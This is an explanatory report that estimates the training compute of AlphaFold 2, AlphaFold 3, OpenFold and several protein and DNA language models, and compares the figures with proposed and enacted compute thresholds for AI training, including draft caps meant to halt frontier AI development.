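# Training compute of protein structure predictors compared with proposed limits on AI training

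## Protein structure predictors, training compute and compute limits

A protein structure predictor is an AI model that estimates a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. In recent years, lawmakers and AI safety researchers have written rules that apply once training an AI model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Some require the developer to notify a regulator, and others, which are still only drafts, would forbid the training. People who favour the strictest limits often say that these would not affect tools like AlphaFold, because training them takes much less computation than training the general models behind chatbots. Readers can check this claim by estimating the computation used to train each tool and comparing it with the limit in each rule.

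### What a structure predictor does

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard types. Biologists write its sequence as a string of letters. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Working out one shape in the laboratory takes months to years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) introduced AlphaFold 2 in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. They put the number of proteins with a known structure at around 100,000, compared with billions of known sequences.

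AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's amino acid sequence and a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), a table of related sequences, mostly from other organisms, in which each row is one sequence and each column is one position in the protein. The alignment provides indirect evidence of the protein's shape. If a change at position 12 tends to come with a change at position 80 across many organisms, the two positions are probably close together in the folded protein, since a mutation in one would upset the fit unless the other changed too. The network passes information back and forth between the alignment and a table of all pairs of positions, then builds a structure. It outputs the coordinates of every atom heavier than hydrogen, with a confidence score for each position. In a blind test of prediction methods in 2020, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångström, less than the width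 of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångström for the next best method.

AlphaFold 3, which followed in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules such as DNA and drug compounds. Here, "AlphaFold-class tool" means AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and structure predictors of similar design.

Biologists widely use these tools. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) estimates that 218,000 articles use elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods, and finds that researchers who build on it submit new experimental structures at a 45% to 49% higher rate. AlphaFold's developers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites as a sign of how far AI is changing the life sciences. A rule that stopped scientists from training the next such tool would harm biological research.

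Protein language models, such as ProGen and the ESM family (which includes ESM-2 and ESM3), learn from very large numbers of protein sequences. They are trained to fill in missing letters or continue a sequence, much as a chatbot's underlying model learns from text. Some can propose new proteins, and researchers can adapt them to many tasks, including structure prediction. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, separates protein language models from specialised models such as AlphaFold because the two groups differ in design, data and the computation they need. The techniques overlap, since Jumper and colleagues also trained AlphaFold 2 to fill in hidden letters in the alignments while it learned to predict structures. But AlphaFold 2's purpose was to predict structures, and its main training data were structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of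 laboratory results.

### Counting in powers of ten

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). They give the example of the Nvidia A100, a common AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The true total would be lower, because real training runs reach only part of a chip's peak speed, a share known as utilisation.

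The relevant limits range from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Each step up in the exponent is a tenfold increase, so these figures are further apart than they look. If 10^22 operations took one day, then at the same pace 10^23 would take ten days, 10^24 would take 100 days, 10^25 nearly three years, and 10^26 more than 27 years. The number in front of the power is an ordinary multiplier, so 4 × 10^24 would take 400 days.

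A model can therefore be compared with a limit by dividing one figure by the other. The Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and a limit of 10^25 FLOP is 2.5 times that. The model would still be under this limit if its true compute were twice the estimate, but not if it were three times the estimate. For models far from any limit, a crude estimate is good enough. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025.

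### Why regulators count training compute

A regulator who wants to act before a dangerous model exists cannot test it, but its developer can estimate the training compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of training data. Developers have good commercial reasons to make this estimate, since a large run costs millions of dollars. Heim and Koessler list the ability to estimate compute before training as one of six advantages.

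Heim and Koessler also argue that training compute roughly tracks what general-purpose models can do, which they call their most important and perhaps most controversial argument. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. Each of these relationships is imprecise, and Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is only "a very crude proxy" for risk. Their argument is about general-purpose models, so it doesn't imply that a structure predictor and a chatbot with equal training compute would be equally dangerous.

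The remaining advantages are practical. Compute is easy to calculate, and a developer cannot easily reduce it without weakening the model. Companies that rent out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code. Runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, and those for 10^25 about $7 million, on what they describe as an optimistic assumption about rental prices. At the same rate, a run of 10^22 operations would cost about $7,000, which a single university laboratory could afford.

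Those who want outright limits value the same properties. In *Chapter 8* of his book-length essay on halting the race to general AI, Aguirre (2025) compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Critics reply that compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* accepts this point but argues that compute still has advantages over many alternatives. AI companies have also begun to discuss other measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers limits tied to a language model's loss, measured by how well it compresses text, and finds three drawbacks. It is hard to see how such a limit would apply to a model that outputs atom coordinates. Operations can be counted for anything that runs on a chip, so a compute rule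 aimed at chatbots can also cover a protein model.

### Reporting thresholds, approval requirements and caps

Compute limits differ in what a developer may do after exceeding them, though journalists and advocates often speak of them as if they were all alike.

A developer that crosses a reporting threshold may still train the model but takes on duties. The best-known legal thresholds work this way. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government, describe how they protected the model and share the results of safety tests if training took more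 than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill that also defined frontier models by a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recounts.

An approval requirement goes further by making the developer get permission before training starts. The authority may refuse or attach conditions, such as inspections or a list of permitted training methods. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of draft treaties, describes proposals to reserve all training above a certain size for one international laboratory, which would effectively ban such training by anyone else.

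A compute cap forbids training above a set limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes ways to prevent training runs "beyond a critical compute threshold", either by restricting access to the necessary chips or by controlling how the chips operate. A cap can limit the total number of operations or the hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines both forms, including caps as strict as the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or eight H100 chips.

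Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) combine these instruments in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban begins at a tenth of the amount that triggers paperwork in Europe. Heim and Koessler write instead that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds. Scher and colleagues start low because, they argue, nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. The choice matters for scientific tools because they are more likely to reach a low limit than a high one.

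### The claim and how to check it

The claim tested here is that a cap on large training runs would stop the development of more powerful general AI without restricting scientific work like AlphaFold. Aguirre makes a version of this claim in *Keep The Future Human*, where he writes that under compute caps "Tool AI would still be an enormous industry". He uses "Tool AI" to mean systems that remain under human control. He says narrow systems for scientific prediction use far less computation than his proposed limits allow.

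Scher and colleagues similarly hope to keep the research restrictions that go with their cap narrow enough to allow "safe and beneficial narrow AI models to be created". They also promise explicit exceptions for safe, application-specific uses, such as self-driving cars. An exception is a weaker assurance than a wide numerical margin, because it has to be written into the rule and someone has to decide who qualifies.

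There was some reason to expect the claim to hold. In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that AI researchers would turn from "brute-force" growth in computing towards methods focused on particular applications, and pointed to AlphaFold. Good design can replace some computation, but how much it replaced in AlphaFold's case has to be measured. The weaker version of the claim is that the present AlphaFold could stay in use. This would be true under almost any cap, because a cap on training does not by itself stop anyone from using existing models. The stronger version is that scientists could train such a tool again from scratch, and could train its successors.

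To test that version against a particular rule, a checker has to answer four questions.

1. How much compute did the tool use? Developers of scientific models seldom publish a total. An outsider has to work it out from the chips and the training time, or from the size of the model and its data, and should state how far off the answer could be.

2. What does the rule count? A recital of the EU AI Act includes "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning", while Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. AlphaFold 2 shows why the wording matters. Jumper and colleagues had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained the same design again from scratch on a mixture of these and laboratory data. A broad rule might add the cost of making those predictions, and perhaps the cost of the earlier network as well.

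3. Which models does the rule cover? The EU's requirements at 10^25 FLOP fall on providers of general-purpose AI, as Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, note, so a protein model's purpose matters as well as its size. Other rules add a test of money. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic proposed a law for developers who train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A cap that covers every training run has no such filter, and then the number alone decides.

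4. What follows from crossing the line? A laboratory can file a notification and continue. If it needs approval, it may lose months, or have to drop a new method that the authority has not yet accepted. Under a cap it has to shrink the model or give up the project.

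## How much compute trained AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

The AlphaFold 2 paper reports the chips and the training time but gives no total in FLOP. Multiplying chip time by chip speed, and allowing for idle time, gives about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for AlphaFold 2 and about 4 × 10^22 for AlphaFold 3. The AlphaFold 2 estimate relies on published hardware details and one assumption, while the AlphaFold 3 estimate is less certain because the hardware used is harder to confirm. Other groups have trained copies of AlphaFold 2 on hardware that could have done several times as much arithmetic as DeepMind's, so the same calculation gives a much larger figure for their runs even though the network is the same.

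### The hardware method

The estimate has four terms:

training compute = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, uses this formula when developers report their hardware but not their total compute. In its worked example, training an image model took about 2,500 days of V100 time. The V100 is an older AI chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, the total comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

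Chips handle 16-bit numbers faster than 32-bit numbers, so manufacturers list several peak speeds for the same chip. The A100's 312 trillion FLOP/s is for 16-bit numbers. Manufacturers also advertise a speed twice as high, but it applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zero, so it is normally the wrong figure for estimating training compute.

Utilisation is usually the least certain term, because developers seldom report it. Epoch AI puts it at around 30% to 50% for large training runs. If it is the only unknown, Epoch AI labels the estimate "Confident", meaning there is a 90% chance that the true figure lies within a factor of three. If the chips or the training time are also uncertain, the range widens to a factor of ten or about 31.

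Leaving out utilisation gives the peak total, the number of operations the chips would have performed if they had run at full speed throughout. If the chip count, time and speed are right, the true total cannot be higher.

### AlphaFold 2

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on Google's TPU v3 chips, which have two cores each, and reported the hardware in cores. Each core processed one protein fragment at a time and each batch contained 128 fragments, so the run used 128 cores, or 64 chips. Google rates the chip at about 123 trillion FLOP/s, or about 61.5 trillion per core. Initial training took about a week and fine-tuning on longer fragments took about four more days, for a total of about 11 days, or 950,400 seconds.

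128 cores × 950,400 seconds × 61.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP at peak

7.5 × 10^21 × 40% utilisation ≈ 3 × 10^21 FLOP

This covers one training run of one network, and leaves out the preliminary network and the sister models that DeepMind also trained.

Later papers are less precise about the unit. *ScaleFold* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2024) says that AlphaFold 2 trained on "128 TPUs". Reading this as 128 chips gives 6 × 10^21 FLOP, twice the correct figure. *MegaFold* (La, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) mentions "11 days on 128 GPUs" while discussing AlphaFold 3's training time, but the paper it cites is about speeding up AlphaFold 2, and DeepMind's 11-day run used TPU cores. If the 128 processors had been A100s, the peak total would be 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about five times too high and attributed to the wrong model.

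The 40% figure is the middle of Epoch AI's range, which is based mainly on experience with language models. Structure predictors probably achieve a lower percentage, according to evidence from groups that have trained the same network on other chips and measured how long each part of training took.

### Training the same network on other chips

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 without the code needed to train it. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the training procedure and trained the network from scratch, matching AlphaFold 2's accuracy. They report using about 50,000 GPU-hours on 44 A100s, or about 47 days. At the A100's peak speed, that would be 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP, more than seven times AlphaFold 2's total at its own chips' peak speed.

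The chipmaker NVIDIA later reported that OpenFold needed just over eight days on 128 A100s, about half as many GPU-hours. Zhu and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, then used their faster training method, ScaleFold, to complete the initial phase in ten hours on up to 2,080 H100s. A smaller version of that run took 12 hours on 1,056 H100s. The H100's peak speed is about 989 trillion FLOP/s.

| Run | Hardware and time | Processor-hours | Peak total (FLOP) |
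|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 128 TPU v3 cores, 11 days | 33,800 (cores) | 7.5 × 10^21 |
| OpenFold, first full run | 44 A100s, about 47 days | 50,000 | 5.6 × 10^22 |
| OpenFold, as timed by NVIDIA | 128 A100s, just over 8 days | 24,600 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| ScaleFold, initial phase only | 1,056 H100s, 12 hours | 12,700 | 4.5 × 10^22 |
| ScaleFold, initial phase only | up to 2,080 H100s, 10 hours | about 20,000 | about 7 × 10^22 |

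These runs trained essentially the same network on broadly similar amounts of data, yet their compute totals, calculated from peak chip performance, differ by almost a factor of ten. The fastest run has the largest total, even though that total excludes fine-tuning. Most of the variation must come from how efficiently each run used its chips.

AlphaFold 2's own run shows that utilisation was low in the others. Its 128 TPU cores cannot have performed more than 7.5 × 10^21 operations in 11 days. OpenFold repeats the calculation, so it cannot have needed many more, and its A100s must have averaged roughly 13% utilisation or less. The comparison is not exact, because Ahdritz and colleagues ran some later phases slightly longer to make up for a data-loading error and also fine-tuned a second set of models.

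### Why utilisation is low

Many of AlphaFold's steps are memory-bound, meaning that the chip's arithmetic units spend most of the step idle while numbers move to and from memory. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales the values in a table, which takes only a few operations per value before the chip writes the result back. By contrast, in a large matrix multiplication the chip uses each number many times after fetching it, so the arithmetic units stay in use.

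Zhu and colleagues measured how OpenFold's training time divides up:

- memory-bound steps took 65% of the time
- matrix multiplications and similar arithmetic-heavy steps took 24%
- the overhead of launching operations took 9%
- copying and clearing memory took the remaining 2%.

Nearly all of the arithmetic happens in the 24%, so overall utilisation could not have been much above 24% even if the chips had run at full speed throughout that part. In practice, the main operations ran well below the hardware's limits. Attention, in which the network computes how much each position should draw on the others, reached 26% of its theoretical performance, and layer normalisation reached 10%.

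Utilisation can be lower on newer chips. The standard version of the training step took 6.76 seconds on A100s and 4.07 seconds on H100s, a speed-up of 1.66 times, but the H100's peak speed is about 3.2 times the A100's. An estimate that assumed the same utilisation for both chips would show the H100 run using nearly twice as much compute, even though both runs did the same calculation.

Using more chips can shorten training but increase the total chip time. Zhu and colleagues report that training fails to converge if a batch contains more than 256 proteins, so a team with more than 256 chips has to split each protein between several of them. Before their improvements, using two chips per protein made training 1.42 times as fast, and using four made it 1.57 times as fast, which took about 2.5 times the chip time for the same work. About a tenth of the data batches also took much longer than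 the rest to prepare, and one late batch could hold up every chip in the run.

ScaleFold reduces this waste by merging small operations, using a more compact number format and training on whichever batch is ready. These changes cut the time per step on H100s to 1.80 seconds without splitting proteins between chips. Splitting each protein across eight chips cut it to 0.65 seconds but almost tripled the chip time per step. That trade was sensible for a team that wanted results the same day, and it explains why a short training run can have a large peak total.

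Jumper and colleagues do not report utilisation for the original TPU run. If it was between 10% and 20%, training AlphaFold 2 took only about 10^21 FLOP. A central estimate of 3 × 10^21 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. An overestimate is the safer error when testing whether a tool fits under a limit.

### Why the language-model shortcut fails

The 6ND rule estimates a language model's training compute without hardware details. It multiplies six by the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) and by the number of training tokens (the small units into which developers divide the data). The rule greatly underestimates the training compute of AlphaFold 2.

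AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million parameters, and its initial training phase used around 10 million fragments of 256 amino acids each. If every amino acid counts as one token, that makes 2.56 billion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the phase would have taken 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. The hardware estimate for the same phase, at 40% utilisation, is 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, more than a thousand times higher.

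The main reason is that AlphaFold 2 processes a protein as tables rather than as a simple list. For a fragment of 256 amino acids, the table of pairs has 256 × 256 cells, or 65,536. The main alignment table, with up to 128 related sequences in this phase, adds 32,768. The network applies its parameters to the cells of these tables, so each parameter is used many more times per amino acid than the rule assumes. Counting each cell as a token raises the answer to 5.5 × 10^20, within a factor of four of the hardware estimate. Some of that agreement is luck, because the count has errors in both directions. It is too high in that most parameters act on only one of the two tables, and too low in that it leaves out several compute-heavy steps.

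The most distinctive of these steps updates each pair of positions using every possible third position, because the distances between three points have to be consistent with each other. With 256 positions, there are about 16.8 million of these three-way combinations, or triangles. Fine-tuning uses fragments of 384 positions, which makes the table of pairs 2.25 times as large and the number of triangles 3.4 times as large without changing the number of parameters.

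AlphaFold 2 also reuses its parameters through recycling, feeding its output back in and running the whole network again. It made four passes in the configuration that Jumper and colleagues analysed. They write that recycling adds only a little training time, so it explains less of the gap than the tables do.

AlphaFold 3 reuses some parameters even more heavily. Its last stage is a diffusion module, which learns to recover atom positions from versions with random noise added. In the initial phase of training, Abramson, Adler and colleagues trained this module on 48 noisy copies of each input, so a batch of 256 inputs produced 12,288 copies (*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, 2024).

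The tables also take up a lot of memory. La and colleagues found that for an input of only 192 tokens, AlphaFold 3's parameters and the values needed to update them occupied about 4 gigabytes, while the intermediate results occupied 107. To save space, OpenFold discards some intermediate results and recalculates them later. Epoch AI counts the backward pass, in which the model calculates how to adjust its parameters, as twice the work of the forward pass, so repeating the whole forward pass would add a third to the total. A hardware estimate includes this repeated work, but a count based on the model's design often leaves it out.

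Epoch AI prefers to count operations directly when it has enough information, because this avoids guessing hardware utilisation. For AlphaFold, that would mean counting layer by layer, with separate sums for each table and each training phase.

### AlphaFold 3 and OpenFold3

Abramson and colleagues describe AlphaFold 3's batch size and input lengths in the main article but leave further training details to a supplement. The figure usually quoted for the hardware is 256 A100s for about 20 days, or 1,728,000 seconds. This should be treated as provisional. It gives:

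256 chips × 1,728,000 seconds × 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP at peak

1.4 × 10^23 × 30% utilisation ≈ 4 × 10^22 FLOP

The number of chips is plausible, since AlphaFold 3 trained on batches of 256 inputs and AlphaFold 2 used one core for each item in the batch. But the batch size can't be used to check the number of days.

The training schedule provides a check on AlphaFold 3's compute that does not depend on its hardware. The *of3p2 technical report* describes training the second preview version of OpenFold3, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3, on 256 H100s with settings taken from AlphaFold 3's supplement. The available copy is unofficial, so its numbers should also be treated with some caution. It lists 131,500 steps of initial training, then fine-tuning stages of 8,000 and 15,500 steps. At 256 inputs per step, the three stages processed about 34 million, 2 million and 4 million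 inputs.

AlphaFold 2's initial phase used 10 million inputs of 256 amino acids. AlphaFold 3's inputs were longer, at 384 tokens in the initial phase and then 640 and 768. The OpenFold3 schedule takes about 12 times as many operations as AlphaFold 2's initial phase if the work per input grows with the square of its length, and about 25 times as many if it grows with the cube. Taking 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for AlphaFold 2's initial phase, the OpenFold3 schedule would need 2.4 × 10^22 to 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

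The hardware estimate of 4 × 10^22 falls inside this range. The agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because the calculation uses the 40% utilisation assumed for AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 3 also does much less computation on alignments than AlphaFold 2 and adds the diffusion module, and it is not clear how far these changes offset each other. The same range serves as an estimate for the OpenFold3 preview, since it was calculated from that model's step counts.

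MegaFold's measurements also give some support for the 20 days. La and colleagues timed a training step in a popular open-source version of AlphaFold 3, using one input of 384 tokens, and the calculation itself took about eight seconds. At that pace, the 131,500 initial steps would take around 12 days with one input per chip, and the fine-tuning stages would add more because their inputs are longer. DeepMind's code and chips may have been faster or slower.

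The same test shows why GPU-hours can be a misleading measure of compute. The GPU sat idle for 65 seconds while a CPU prepared the alignments and other data, then calculated for eight seconds. It was working for only about 11% of the step, and not at full speed. A single step launched more than 37,000 linear-layer operations, compared with 97 for a language model of about the same size. MegaFold prepares much of the data in advance and merges many small operations, which makes training steps up to 1.73 times as fast on NVIDIA's H200 chip.

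DeepMind's own code may have avoided much of this waiting. If it did not, 30% utilisation is too high an estimate for AlphaFold 3. At 10% utilisation, the total would be about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

Epoch AI also publishes a database of biology models that records training compute. If an entry there is based on the same reported chips and training days, a matching figure would be weak confirmation.

### Costs and ranges

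*How much did it cost to train AlphaFold2?*, a personal blog post, prices OpenFold's 50,000 A100-hours at $150,000 to $200,000, or $3 to $4 per hour, depending on the cloud provider. At the same rate, the faster OpenFold run that NVIDIA timed would cost about $75,000 to $100,000. AlphaFold 3's 123,000 A100-hours, if the reported hardware is right, would cost about $370,000 to $490,000. These figures cover only chip rental for the reported training time, not salaries or failed experiments. DeepMind, as part of Google, would not have paid the public price.

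Cost is a poor guide to the number of operations here. At Heim and Koessler's rate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10^21 operations would cost about $2,000. The reproductions cost far more because renters also pay for the hours when chips sit idle.

Ahdritz and colleagues found that OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours, or 3% of the training time. At $3 to $4 per GPU-hour, that much training costs $4,500 to $6,000. At that point, the model has not yet learned some of the less common structural features, and much of the later training removes physically impossible arrangements of atoms from its predictions.

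In the table below, the low estimates for AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 assume 10% utilisation, and the high estimates are their peak totals. OpenFold's low and central figures are the same as AlphaFold 2's, because its training repeats the same calculation. Its high figure assumes full speed during the 24% of the time that Zhu and colleagues attribute to arithmetic-heavy steps. The OpenFold3 figures are those for AlphaFold 2's initial phase multiplied by 12 for the low estimate, 25 for the high one and the midpoint of those factors for the central one.

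| Model | Low (FLOP) | Central (FLOP) | High (FLOP) | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 7.5 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^21 | 7.5 × 10^21 | $75,000–$200,000 to repeat on A100s |
| OpenFold | 7.5 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^22 | $150,000–$200,000 |
| AlphaFold 3 (hardware provisional) | 1.4 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^22 | 1.4 × 10^23 | $370,000–$490,000 |
| OpenFold3, second preview | 6 × 10^21 | 3.5 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^23 | No estimate |

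## How much compute trained protein language models

The leading protein language models took about 5 × 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with about 4 × 10^22 for AlphaFold 3 and 3 × 10^21 for AlphaFold 2. One DNA model probably took about 2 × 10^24. Most of these figures are more reliable than those for AlphaFold, because the 6ND rule works well for protein language models. Structure predictors that use a protein language model as their first stage are awkward cases, because training the structure-predicting part takes little compute but depends on a much larger earlier run.

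### Where the 6ND rule comes from

A transformer, the standard design for language models, applies nearly all of its parameters once to each token. Each application takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Training also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per token. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

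Protein language models fit this description. They process a protein as a single row of tokens, usually one per amino acid, without AlphaFold's large table of pairs. Attention compares positions with each other, so it takes more compute for longer proteins, but it adds fairly little at the lengths these models use.

Developers' own figures agree with the rule. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian* lists the size, training data and compute of ESM C, a family of three protein language models. The largest has 6 billion parameters and processed 6.2 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 2.23 × 10^23 FLOP, while the developers report 2.37 × 10^23. Most of the difference comes from rounding the parameter count in the model's name. Its 80 layers, each 2,560 values wide, imply about 6.3 billion parameters, for which the rule gives 2.34 × 10^23. The developers probably used a similar formula, so the agreement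 confirms how they count compute but is not an independent measurement.

*PROTMODERNBERT* (Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues, 2026) treats the rule's result as a lower bound because the rule leaves out work such as updating the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and processing the blank tokens that pad short proteins. The paper also lists data loading and communication between chips, but these mostly lower utilisation and barely change the total. For a small version of ESM-2 with 150 million parameters, the rule gives 9.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Martínez and colleagues also scaled the reported compute of a similar model and got 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP, a difference of less than 10%.

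### xTrimoPGLM and ESM-2 by both methods

xTrimoPGLM-100B is a protein language model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotech company BioMap Research. According to *xTrimoPGLM* (2024), it has 100 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The dataset contained only about 200 billion amino acids, so training processed each one about five times on average. The rule counts every pass because the chips repeat the computation each time.

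Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* gives the same total and reports that the developers used 768 A100s from 18 January to 30 June 2023. That is 163 days, or about 14.1 million seconds, which allows a check with the hardware method:

768 chips × 14.1 million seconds × 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP at peak

3.4 × 10^24 × 30% utilisation ≈ 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP

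The two estimates are within a factor of two. If the lower one is right, the chips averaged about 18% utilisation over the whole period. This is low for a language model, but the dates probably include crashes, restarts and other pauses. The developers may also have recalculated intermediate results to save memory, which would raise the true count to about 8 × 10^23. The 6ND figure is the better estimate because it doesn't depend on how busy the chips were.

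The largest ESM-2 model, from Meta, has 15 billion parameters. The choice of method matters more for this model because its estimated training compute is close to 10^23 FLOP. Owl Posting's *token parameters in protein language models* quotes the xTrimoPGLM developers as saying that ESM-2 trained on 1 trillion tokens, for which the rule gives 9 × 10^22 FLOP. That token count matches the 500,000 training steps of about 2 million tokens that Martínez and colleagues use for the small version. But *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) mentions ESM-2 results at both 270,000 and 500,000 steps. If the largest model stopped at 270,000 steps of the same size, it processed about 550 billion tokens and took 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

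The hardware usually quoted for ESM-2 is 512 V100s for 60 days, which should be treated as provisional. At peak speed that is 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so 30% utilisation gives 1.0 × 10^23 and 40% gives 1.3 × 10^23. The hardware estimate is therefore at or just above the 10^23 threshold in the 2023 executive order, while the 6ND estimate is below it. The 6ND estimate is more likely to be right, but if Meta recalculated intermediate results and a regulator counted that work, its upper figure would rise by a third, to 1.2 × 10^23. Only Meta could settle the question, using its training logs.

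### ESM3, Evo 2 and later models

ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, works with a protein's sequence, structure and function together and can generate new proteins. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024) reports that the largest version of ESM3 has 98 billion parameters and took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train. EvolutionaryScale wrote in *ESM3* that it believed this was the most compute ever used to train a biological model.

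The same paper gives the size of the training set as 771 billion unique tokens. With that number, the 6ND rule gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the reported total, probably because the model read the data more than once. The reported 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP implies that it processed about 1.8 trillion tokens, or each unique token about 2.4 times on average. Using the size of a dataset in place of the number of tokens processed underestimates training compute whenever a model reads its data more than once.

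Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, is a DNA model, but it is included here because a rule on biological sequence data or a cap on all large training runs would cover it too. Epoch AI's survey of biology models gives its size as 40 billion parameters. With the usually quoted 9.3 trillion tokens of training data, that gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, in line with the usually cited total of about 2 × 10^24. Both numbers are provisional. The survey puts the top of the range of reported training compute at 10^24 FLOP, which agrees only to the nearest power of ten.

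| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | 6ND estimate (FLOP) | Other figure (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 15B | 15 billion | 0.55–1 trillion | 5–9 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^23 (hardware, provisional) |
| ESM C 6B | 6 billion | 6.2 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 | 2.37 × 10^23 (developers) |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 (hardware) |
| ESM3 98B | 98 billion | about 1.8 trillion (inferred) | none independent of the developers' figure | 1.07 × 10^24 (developers) |
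| Evo 2 40B (DNA) | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion (provisional) | 2.2 × 10^24 | about 2 × 10^24 (provisional) |

There is no good evidence of a larger biological model since Evo 2. Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024, and lists Evo 2 and xTrimo's 100-billion-parameter model among the largest. It estimates that the largest biology-specific training runs used about a hundredth of the compute used for leading general models. However, the survey has compute estimates for only a small share of its models, and Epoch AI says it knows little about what drug and biotech companies train in-house.

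The most prominent release of 2026 came from Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. On 27 May, it released a protein language model, a structure predictor and an atlas of proteins, as Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) reported. The largest version of the language model, ESM C, took less than a quarter of ESM3's compute to train. Epoch AI thinks that the supply and quality of data limit biological models more than compute does. Cost may also limit them, since Epoch AI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs in the "high millions of dollars", roughly ten times what Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental rate implies.

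### Why these runs are larger than AlphaFold's

Epoch AI counts roughly 7 billion protein sequences in the main public databases and 213,000 laboratory-determined structures in the Protein Data Bank, or about 33,000 sequences for every structure. Most of the sequences come from DNA sequencing, with software translating the genes into amino acids. A protein language model can learn from sequences alone, so its developers can use far more data than they could if it needed structures.

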